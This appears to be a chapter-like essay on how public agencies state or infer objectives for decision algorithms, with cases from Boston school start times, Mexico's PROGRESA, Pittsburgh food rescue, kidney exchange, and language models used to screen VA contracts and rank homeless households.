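In 1990 Boston divided its public schools into three groups, which started at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but they never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although researchers have linked early starts to depression, obesity and car accidents among teenagers. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods. The district couldn't easily change the start times, because staggering them allowed one bus to serve several schools, and the district planned its bus routes by hand.

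Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the software that they built at MIT to choose the times. The decision variable is a start time for each school, and the software minimises a weighted sum of costs, one for each aim. Every cost has the form

Σ a(S) + Σ b(S, S′)

where a(S) depends on the start time of one school, S, and b(S, S′) depends on the times of a pair of schools. The number of teenagers who start before 8:00 is a cost of the first kind. The second kind can represent how hard it is for one bus to serve both schools.

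A consultation that began in 2016 produced four aims: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower spending on buses, so that the money could go to classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all of them equitably. The researchers explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs, and officials chose one schedule.

| | Existing times | Plan |
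|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |

The plan would also have freed up to $18 million for classrooms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, puts the figure at up to $15 million in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). She reports that about 54% of pupils in every major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the times most parents prefer. Under the old schedule, only 39% of white pupils started then, and that hour was not the most common start window for any other group.

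On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future schedules should optimise the stated criteria. The next day, the district announced new start times for 105 of its 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), and some children would have had to start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a School Committee meeting, and about 80 people testified against the schedule. On 22 December the superintendent withdrew it because it had disrupted families more than the district intended.

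### Why the plan failed

The early starts for small children followed from the aims, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the district has 600 bus runs to make each morning. With three start times, each bus can make three runs, so the district needs 200 buses. With two start times, it needs 300. To save money by using three start times, the district has to start some schools at 7:30. These can't be high schools if teenagers are to start after 8:00. Elementary schools can't start at 9:30 if their pupils are to leave before 4:00, so they get the 7:30 start.

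Boston school officials seem not to have asked parents about the tradeoff in their plan to change school start times. In the *Bay State Banner* article "BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students", the Boston Education Justice Alliance, a campaign group, wrote that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later starts for high schools. But officials never asked them whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools, and nearly half of elementary pupils would have started early under the plan.

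The researchers saw the protests differently. Joi Ito, an MIT professor, had co-signed a newspaper article that criticised the changes and blamed the city's political process for them. He writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers then asked to meet him and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although only about 15% of families in the school system are. He came to believe that people would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for.

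Privileged families resisted the plan, but so did the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, which argued that poorer households would find it hardest to adjust. A parent who can't change her shift gains little from a fairer distribution of start times if her own child's start time moves by two hours.

Some evidence also counts against Ito's view that better explanation would have produced agreement. When the district surveyed families and staff about start times, they disagreed widely, even within the same school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Goodman thinks more explanation might have helped, but that the changes may simply have been unacceptable to too many families. She suggests that if parents had been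 able to try out the model, they might have chosen more stability and less equity.

Boston doesn't fit the argument for unstated aims very well either. The School Committee's vote on the aims was unanimous, and the trouble started when parents saw the times. If stating the aims had broken the agreement, the trouble should have started with the vote. Sunstein's lecture mainly defends agreement on a particular case without a shared theory, which he distinguishes from agreement on a principle without agreement on particular cases. Boston had the second kind. Its residents could all support healthier teenagers and fairer schedules without having agreed to a 7:15 start for their own children. Boston made its aims explicit, but a list of criteria leaves out how much of one to give up for another, so much of the tradeoff remained unstated.

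The protest did expose an omission. None of the four aims was to avoid disrupting families' routines, and the plan changed start times at 84% of schools. The formula could have included this aim. For example, a(S) could have multiplied the change in a school's start time, in minutes, by its number of pupils, and b(S, S′) could have penalised very different times at two schools that share many families. A constraint could also have barred any change of more than an hour. Bertsimas and colleagues say they could model the families' concerns in this way.

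The district abandoned the new times, although it kept the bus routes, which save $3 million to $5 million a year. On the optimistic account, it would have corrected the formula and run it again. Publishing an aim helped people find the fault, but it didn't give officials a reason to try again rather than keep the old schedule.

A fault is more likely to be corrected when it is in the software and the software's owner wants to fix it, as with the health algorithm that predicted costs. An earlier Boston system, which assigned pupils to schools, had the published aim of giving families good schools close to home. According to Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found*, researchers who checked the system found this aim impossible to achieve because the city's good schools were unevenly distributed. They could discover this because the aim was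 stated, but no change to the formula could have put a good school in every neighbourhood.

### Who gains from vagueness

Lindblom defended muddling through against the worry that it neglects important interests. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he argued that every important value has a watchdog, so bargaining can protect more of what society cares about than any attempt to consider everything at once.

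In Boston, people defending their family routines stopped the plan in about two weeks. Nobody had defended teenagers' sleep as effectively in the 27 years before it. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils returned fewer of the district's surveys, and Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change start times one school at a time, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. Vague aims therefore protect a compromise among the people who took part in making it, and can hide its disadvantages for everyone else.

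Vagueness can also pass the decision to somebody else. Sunstein notes that legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving people outside the agreement to define them. If a ministry gives an equally vague instruction to a software contractor, an engineer may have to decide what it means. Coyle's compromise then holds only in the legislature, because the program contains a definite tradeoff that no legislator chose.

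Sunstein's argument is also mainly about judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and lack a democratic mandate for grand theories. He does not object to such theories in democratic politics, where they have driven movements such as the women's rights movement. He also co-wrote, with Kleinberg and two others, the 2019 paper that welcomes explicit objectives. The two positions are compatible, since a judge can keep quiet about the purpose of a law while a company or ministry has to disclose what its software maximises. But a school board that sets start times for a whole city is more like a legislature than a court, so his argument gives it little excuse to leave its priorities unstated.

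### Choosing a schedule without a formula

Two of the three Boston researchers later took a different approach when they helped San Francisco change its school start times (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*). California had passed a law that barred high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00, and San Francisco's schools did not comply.

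The researchers found thousands of schedules that would keep bus costs reasonable and put them into a spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes for the conditions they cared about and see the best remaining options. They did this instead of asking the district for its weights and then presenting the best schedule. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, a simpler estimate of bus costs let the software produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. By April 2021 the district had chosen new times for its 133 schools. The new times save nearly $5.5 million a year.

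A year later, the researchers surveyed elementary school families and staff. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives the survey's size as nearly 28,000 and reports that a majority approved of the changes. A student project at Georgia Tech (2023) found an average satisfaction score of 3.26, slightly on the satisfied side, with averages of 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

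San Francisco's case is the closest to a second trial of the Boston idea, and it went much better, but the method may not be the only reason. Boston kept its old schedule, but the state law ruled out that option for San Francisco. San Francisco's pupils were also studying at home because of the pandemic, so families had fewer routines to protect. The researchers who report the success also designed the tools.

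Still, San Francisco shows that a government can use an optimiser without first agreeing on a single objective. Its officials agreed on a particular schedule, much as Lindblom and Sunstein would recommend, and they could see what each option would cost. The disadvantage is that a parent who asks why her child's school starts at 7:50 can't look up a weight and dispute it, though she can ask to see any rejected schedules the district kept.

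### Problems that change as people work on them

Lindblom thought that comparing every policy against every value would require an enormous amount of calculation. *Modeling Through* (Calo, 2022) revisits Lindblom's argument in light of supercomputers and AI. Computers have reduced this obstacle, since the MIT software could pick a schedule for Boston from about 10¹²⁰ possibilities. The other obstacle, finding out how much people value each aim, remains.

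The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber went further than Lindblom and claimed that some public problems have no definitive formulation. If they are right, officials who try to write down the complete objective will never finish, no matter how honest they are or how long they consult.

School start times give this claim some support. Before Boston commissioned its algorithm, few parents had thought about how high school start times affected teenagers' sleep, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer*. Once the district published a schedule, people's idea of the problem changed again, as many parents discovered that they cared about something else, such as whether their children's two schools would start 90 minutes apart.

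*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tests how much people might leave out of a first statement of their goals. The experiment used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with 10 schools and three possible start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. Language models played parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden formula that scored every schedule. A second program had to find the schedule that its simulated client would like best. It succeeded 17% of the time when the client tried to explain everything in one message, and 65% when the two could discuss proposed schedules.

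This result supports showing people concrete options before asking them to settle on an objective. But it can't test Rittel and Webber's claim, because every simulated client had a fixed formula to discover, and real parents may not have one. Each conversation also had only one client, so the program never had to choose between a parent who wanted a later start and a bus coordinator who wanted a cheaper route.

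Even if a problem has no final formulation, a district has to set school start times, whether or not it writes down an objective. It can write a draft objective, publish the start times that would result for each school, and let families object before it votes. Boston published its times the day after the vote.

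## Inferring the objective from past decisions or public votes

Even if a school district lets families object to a draft objective, somebody has to write the draft. Some economists and computer scientists would rather infer the objective from decisions a government has already made or from choices people make in surveys. An analyst could then calculate how much of one aim to give up for another, so officials would not have to say.

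### What a ranking implies

PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997, paid poor households an average of about $20 a month, with conditions such as school attendance and doctor's visits. It prioritised households using a poverty score, which ranked indigenous households well ahead of similar non-indigenous ones. The government may have wanted to favour indigenous households, or it may have cared equally about everyone and put them first because they would gain more from the money. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) sets out a method for telling these explanations apart.

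Suppose a programme has money for one of two households. The payment would improve household P's well-being by 3 units and household Q's by 2, and the programme pays P. If w_P and w_Q are the two welfare weights, this choice makes sense when

3 × w_P > 2 × w_Q

so w_P must be more than two-thirds of w_Q. The officials may value P more than Q, but they may also value the two equally, or value P up to a third less. If P would gain only 1 unit, paying P would make sense only if P counted more than twice as much as Q.

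A single comparison of two households only limits the range of possible weights. The PROGRESA data contain a ranking of 7,767 households, and the roughly 30 million pairs in it together narrow that range a great deal.

Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each household gained from the programme. The government had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000, so the researchers could compare the two groups. On average, the payments raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness among young children, but had little effect on school attendance. The researchers then used characteristics such as a household's income and the ages of its members to predict its own gains.

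Next, they wrote the value of paying household i as

Vᵢ = wᵢ × (a + Σ bⱼgᵢⱼ)

where gᵢⱼ is the household's predicted gain on outcome j, bⱼ is the weight on that outcome, and a is the value of paying a household whatever the results. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's size and income, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The model allows for mistakes in the ranking. Of two households with values V₁ and V₂, the first comes out ahead with probability e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂). A computer then searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely.

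The method works only if some characteristics affect a household's gains but not its welfare weight. The researchers assume, for example, that officials did not care how many women aged 20 to 34 lived in a household, although this number helps predict its gains. Under this assumption, they can compare households that officials valued equally but that gained different amounts. If officials did care about the number of young women, the researchers would mistake part of that concern for a concern about outcomes.

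The table converts the main results into ratios. A ratio of 1 means the characteristic does not affect how much a household counts.

| Characteristic | Ranking alone | After allowing for gains | Mexican residents, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

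The ranking alone implies that an indigenous household counted almost twice as much as another. Once the researchers allow for indigenous households' larger gains in consumption, the estimated weight falls to 0.84, or 16% less than another household's. That estimate rises above 1 if they measure consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, or if they use only whether a household was eligible rather than its exact rank. If they leave consumption out, the result is close to that from the ranking alone. The study therefore gives good evidence that larger gains in consumption can explain most of the apparent favouritism, but only weak evidence that the score put indigenous households at a disadvantage.

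The method also estimates how much each outcome mattered. Policy documents emphasised health and education, but in the estimates about 55% of the programme's value came from the payment itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. This doesn't mean that officials were indifferent to schooling, because for anything that parents partly choose themselves, the method measures only how far the policy's valuation differs from the parents' own.

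VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) calls such an exercise a value audit. It suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine plan and take the results to a public hearing without permission from the officials in charge. The charity would still need estimates of who gains from the vaccine, which usually require an experiment first.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like values

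The calculation for P and Q used the true gains, but officials act on the gains they expect. Suppose they value the two households equally and expect P to gain 3 units and Q to gain 2, so they pay P. An experiment later shows that P gained 1 and Q would have gained 2. An analyst who combines the ranking with these results will conclude that officials value P more than twice as much as Q, although they only misjudged the effects of the money.

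The same ranking is therefore consistent with many different values, depending on what officials believed. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that officials who dislike the weights implied by their policy can change the policy. That is a good reason to audit a policy, but a poor reason to copy its weights into software. If a mistake about cash payments produced a weight of 2 for households like P, and a ministry programmed that weight into a system that allocates housing, the system would put P ahead of a household that would gain almost twice as much from a home.

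PROGRESA's scoring method gave officials even less opportunity to express a view about each group. They classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical method to predict that classification from other characteristics. The 0.84 may therefore be a by-product of predicting poverty rather than a view that anyone in the government held about indigenous households. Past decisions can also contain prejudice, so judges' bail decisions would be a risky source of objectives.

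Surveys avoid the problem of unknown beliefs, because the question can state how much each person would gain. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) doubts that economists will learn much about people's views on distribution from their observed behaviour, and *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that a survey can offer choices that never arise in real life. But respondents don't have to live with what they choose.

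### Deciding who gets donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer neighbourhoods would often mean longer drives for volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to design the matching rule.

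Each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since their last donation. Suppose a volunteer sends food to a pantry 12 miles away in an area with 30% poverty instead of one 5 miles away with 10% poverty. She has accepted 7 extra miles for 20 points of poverty, so each point is worth at least 0.35 miles to her. If she then refuses to drive 5 extra miles for 5 more points, a point is worth at most 1 mile. Further choices narrow the range. Few people answer with perfect consistency, so a statistical model estimates the weights that best fit her answers.

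Participants could also write their own scoring rules, compare them with the model's, and pick whichever represented them better. Some food-rescue participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that their models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, under which a recipient in position k on a list of m gets m − k points from each voter. A staff member sees the recipients with the highest totals and makes the final decision. In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making journeys longer.

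The people who voted were a narrow group. Lee and colleagues began with 23 participants, of whom 15 completed every session, and all but one were white. None took part as a recipient of the food. The researchers explain that recipients rarely know where the food comes from and that pantry staff could speak for them. A pantry manager may well know what her clients need, but she also has an interest in how many donations her pantry gets.

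### Choosing between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used a similar approach for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. An exchange finds groups of these patients who can trade donors.

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics should affect a patient's priority. Age was the most popular, with 80 people in favour and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next. The researchers dropped everything less popular, including whether a patient had dependants (18 to 5).

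They then made up eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons. Opinion was more divided over the 70-year-old with the same habits and health, who won 56%, and over the 30-year-old who drank heavily and was in remission, who won 43.5%.

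The researchers used these answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. A common method sets the ratio of two patients' weights equal to the ratio of people who chose each one, so if 80% choose the first, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. A weight calculated this way measures how many people agree, but is little evidence of how strongly they feel. The ratio is 4 whether the 80% think the first patient has a slightly better claim or a much better one.

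Freedman and colleagues limited the effect of the weights by using them only to break ties. The software first finds every way to achieve the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the weights to choose among them. In simulations, the order of the weights had a large effect on patients whose blood types made them hard to match, but the exact size of the weights made little difference. For example, if two solutions are the same except that one includes patient X and the other patient Y, the patient with the higher weight gets the kidney, even if the weights are 1.01 and 1.

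The survey did not ask whether the number of transplants should always come first. The researchers had already decided that it should, which ruled out choosing two transplants for young parents over three for elderly patients, though some people might prefer that. Their decision is easy to defend, and it probably affects more patients than the survey does. The study was a proof of concept, and the researchers say a real exchange would need to involve doctors, patients and policymakers.

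### How much people disagreed

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate weights for each person from the food-rescue choices and from a different set of kidney choices. In both datasets, people had fairly similar priorities and differed mainly in how strongly they held them. People disagreed more about the priorities themselves when they judged chatbot answers or dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one group of people or another.

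This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask the public about allocating kidneys or food, but the model infers how "strongly" people prefer an option from how consistently they answer. A person who answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one who hardly minds which option wins. If a designer simply adds up everyone's weights, careful respondents will count for more.

### Arrow's theorem

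Even if every person's ranking is known exactly, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can have all the properties people might want. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, and each voter ranks every option. The rule must produce a collective ranking from any set of votes, and that ranking can't go round in a circle. Arrow added three further conditions:

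- If everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- The collective order of a and b depends only on how voters rank a against b, whatever they think of other options.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem shows that these requirements are incompatible. Majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did for the three sentencing commissioners. The Borda rule breaks the second condition. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three recipients a, b, c, and another ranks them b, c, a. Recipient a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins. If c closes down, a and b tie with 1 point each, although neither voter has changed how they rank a against b. A hopeless third applicant had a similar effect on the loan scheme.

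The theorem rules out a perfect general method, so a designer who says that software will simply do what the public wants has left out the choice among imperfect ones. Voting can still be useful. Majority rule works well when there are only two options, and a rule that violates one of the conditions for some sets of votes may cause no trouble with the votes people actually cast, especially if they have similar priorities.

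Majority votes also can't go in a circle on some kinds of question. Say a city is voting on how many miles a volunteer should drive for each extra point of poverty, and everyone prefers numbers closer to their own ideal. The median ideal then wins or ties a majority vote against any other number. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) similarly uses medians to turn a British survey into welfare weights. For example, moving 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 on a scale beats moving 1,500 from level 8 to level 9, because the median weight is 100 for the lower step and 50 for the higher one. The richest respondents were somewhat more averse to inequality than the poorest, so the weights depend on who fills in the survey.

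Arrow's voters supply only rankings. If they could also report how much they gain or lose on a common scale, a designer could add up the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain rationality conditions, a collective preference must be a weighted sum of individual ones. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and nobody has found a common scale for comparing gains between people. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they gain or lose.

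One remedy is to have people vote on each case, asking them only which option they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model nobody can then gain by lying. However, the vote does not measure how much people care. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 unit from a decision and a tenth person would lose 20. The decision passes by nine to one, despite a net loss of 11 units. A designer could block it by adding a constraint that nobody may lose more than 5 units. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a constraint has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects, but they leave open who should set it.

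Other designers have stopped looking for a single collective ranking. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for residents to divide a public budget. The method assigns virtual budgets for funding projects to both the participants and the values the group has agreed on. A committee of citizens sets some of the rule's parameters before it runs, and afterwards everyone gets a receipt that shows where their share went. This protects minorities better than a majority vote on every project would, but it suits divisible budgets rather than all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to embargo an oil tanker.

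### Choosing from the frontier

Officials can also choose from the options on the efficient frontier, as San Francisco officials did with school start times. Björkegren and colleagues calculated what PROGRESA could have achieved by paying the same number of households but choosing them differently.

| What the ranking values | Average consumption, compared with actual policy | Missed school days per child, monthly | Sick days per child, monthly |
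|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Only consumption | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |
| Residents' stated values | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |

An official who has never thought about the value of a sick day can use this table to ask herself whether she would accept 0.9% less consumption for 7% fewer sick days. Her answer also limits the weights she could hold, so an analyst could infer them and apply them to the next programme, provided she still agrees.

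The residents' policy is better than the actual one in every column, but the columns show averages and leave out who gains. The actual policy gave more priority to households whose heads had little education, and someone who cares most about those households could reasonably keep it. The choice of columns can therefore make a sensible option look like a mistake. The figures are also uncertain. The gap in missed school days between the actual policy and the best one is 0.023, smaller than the standard error on the programme's average effect on attendance.

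*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) proposes an objective that officials can adjust with a single parameter, α. The objective is the average outcome among the worst-off share α of the population. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it depends only on the worst-off person. For example, four trainees might earn 10, 20, 30 and 60 under one policy and 16, 20, 28 and 40 under another. The first policy has the higher ordinary average (30 against 26), but at α = 1/2 the second is better, because the two lowest earners average 18 under it and 15 under the first.

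| Share that counts (α) | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 26 |

The second policy scores higher unless the objective gives enough weight to the highest earner. Using data from an American job-training experiment, Fan and colleagues found that policies designed for the bottom 25% or 30% did reasonably well by a range of measures, while policies designed for the average could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%. They advise choosing α using "domain knowledge". An expert in job training can say how each setting would affect people's earnings, but how much the top earner should count is a political question.

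Members of the public find frontiers harder to use. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) reports a test of an online game about biofuels and road charges, which 53 people played 241 times. Players easily ranked aims such as cheap food and low emissions. They then had to pick the best policy by comparing charts of how well each option met every aim, and many found this too complicated. A ranking of aims is a poor substitute for that comparison because, like Boston's list of criteria, it leaves out the tradeoffs. Software that follows the ranking strictly will choose a policy that scores 10 on the top aim and 2 on all the others over one that scores 9 on everything.

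### Software that asks

Each of these methods produces an objective that the system then treats as correct. The computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues have proposed that a system instead remain uncertain about what people want and treat people's choices as evidence. This uncertainty would give the system a reason to ask before it acts.

Suppose a system is considering a new school timetable. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the timetable is worth 10 to the district and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20, because it may disrupt families more than anyone has said. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system asks first, and the district approves only a good timetable, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action,

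E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so asking someone who knows the answer is never worse than guessing, as long as it costs nothing. A system that was certain of its objective would see no benefit in asking, even if the objective was wrong.

The argument depends on how often the district decides correctly. If it makes the wrong decision with the same probability e whether the timetable is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 14e. This is negative when e is above about 0.43, and the system would then do better to leave the timetable alone.

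Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an objective to an incomplete contract. A builder and a client can't write a contract that covers every possible problem, so they rely on custom, or in the end on a court, to settle what it leaves out. Software has no such background unless its designers supply one. The comparison fits Boston's school timetable because the stated aims didn't mention disruption. A system designed to allow for gaps in its objective might have flagged a 7:15 start for review before the district announced it.

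But this proposal works best when there is one person to ask, or a group that agrees. Suppose the timetable is worth 10 to one family and −20 to another, and both say so honestly. The system has no uncertainty left about what either family wants, yet it still can't determine what to do, and asking more questions wouldn't help. It could treat the disagreement as uncertainty, so that when 60% of families approve, it assumes a 0.6 chance that the timetable is good. This average would give every family the same weight, without anyone having decided that this was fair. The system would face the same problem with two senators who want sanctions for different reasons, however often it consulted them.

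The system's designers also have to decide whom it should ask. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service in which a minister picks the software and caseworkers make the final decisions. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the minister has no control over which objective the service pursues. Even a tight limit on changes leaves caseworkers a lot of power. Suppose the software recommends 100 of 1,000 jobseekers for training, 50 women and 50 men, because the minister wants to reduce unemployment among women. Caseworkers may change the decision for 5% of the jobseekers, or 50 people. By replacing 25 of the women with 25 men who had missed out, they can halve the number of women in training. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that the minister could choose software that performs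 best under the least helpful decisions caseworkers might make, or explain the goals to them more clearly. Neither would resolve the disagreement if the caseworkers understood the goals and thought they were wrong.

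## Instructions in ordinary language: language models as decision systems

A language model, like a caseworker, can act on an instruction that doesn't specify exactly what the minister wants. If an official describes two firms to a model and asks it to lend to "the more deserving firm", it will name one within seconds, even though nobody has said whether "deserving" means likely to save jobs or likely to repay the loan.

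A language model produces text by calculating, word by word, what is likely to come next. Its developers set billions of internal numbers, first by training it on vast amounts of writing and then by rewarding answers that score well with people or other programs. If θ stands for all those numbers, the model's chance of choosing firm A is

P(A | instruction, case, θ)

Any competent model told to "lend to the firm that would save more jobs" will choose A, whatever its θ. If it is told to "lend to the more deserving firm", its choice depends on θ. A model that then picks A has acted as if one job were worth at least 1.33 percentage points of repayment chance. Neither the official nor the model's developers, who wanted a helpful general assistant, considered what a job is worth to this loan scheme.

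A system that takes instructions in ordinary language still needs an objective. It can start work before anyone has supplied one, in which case its training determines how it trades off competing goals.

### The veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, has about 76,000 contracts. In March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. He finished the first version of a tool on his second day, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that obtained the code and published its findings that June. The tool sent contracts to an OpenAI language model with instructions to judge whether each was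 "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the wording of the prompt, the written instructions that Lavingia gave the model. These were the main criteria:

| Kind of contract | Label |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable |
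| Necessary consultants whose work the VA can't take over | Not munchable |
| Anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care | Munchable |
| Services that the VA's own employees could easily provide | Munchable |

Lavingia gave examples of direct patient care, including physical examinations, medication and the maintenance of critical medical equipment. He did not define "critical", "necessary" or "core medical", and he gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words.

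The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica's line-by-line analysis found that the model had flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was too far removed from patients. It also flagged many audits, which Lavingia had listed as exceptions. It flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had written "not found" in every field for that contract.

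Some of these errors were technical. Lavingia had to use an old model that the VA already had under contract, and a newer one that read whole documents would probably get most of the values right and recognise the lifts. But no model could have learned from the prompt how much risk to patients the VA would accept to save money. Suppose wrongly cancelling a contract does nine times as much harm as rightly cancelling one does good. By the same algebra as for the loan cut-off, the tool should then flag a contract only if there is a more than 90% chance that the VA can do without it. A contract the model has no information about can't meet that standard. Lavingia never stated a ratio, but he revised the prompt after earlier errors. ProPublica found that all these corrections concerned contracts the model had failed to flag, so each one made cancelling easier.

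The prompt also left out a constraint, the VA's hiring freeze. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because employees could supposedly do the work. Lavingia knew about the freeze and told ProPublica that some of these jobs might be better left to contractors.

The VA's press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, examined every contract several times before any cancellation. Lavingia also said that nobody ended a contract without human review, and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. This defence matters because it means the tool produced a list of candidates rather than decisions, but it is hard to check. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research,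 but could not establish whether the tool was the reason. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's lists.

### Ranking homeless households

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when an instruction gives no standard. They asked eight models to choose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, while the other went to an emergency shelter. The prompt described both services and mentioned need and available resources, but did not say whether to favour the household in greater danger or the one more likely to stay housed afterwards.

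The models filled this gap differently. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight mostly favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 did so only 6% of the time. An agency that switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have reversed its policy even with the same prompt.

The researchers then had two models rank real households in St. Louis using the households' answers to official questionnaires. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs, and a standard method turned its choices into a ranking. They did this twice per model and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

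| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Llama's rankings also had a slight negative correlation with the city's vulnerability score, and DeepSeek's had a slight positive one. The prompt asked whom to prioritise, not who was most vulnerable, so a model that favoured people likely to stay housed would disagree with the city's score without misunderstanding anything. Pokharel and colleagues nonetheless treat the results as a failure to judge vulnerability. The models were very small, with seven or eight billion parameters, because confidential data had to stay on the researchers' own computers. Their unstable rankings are therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

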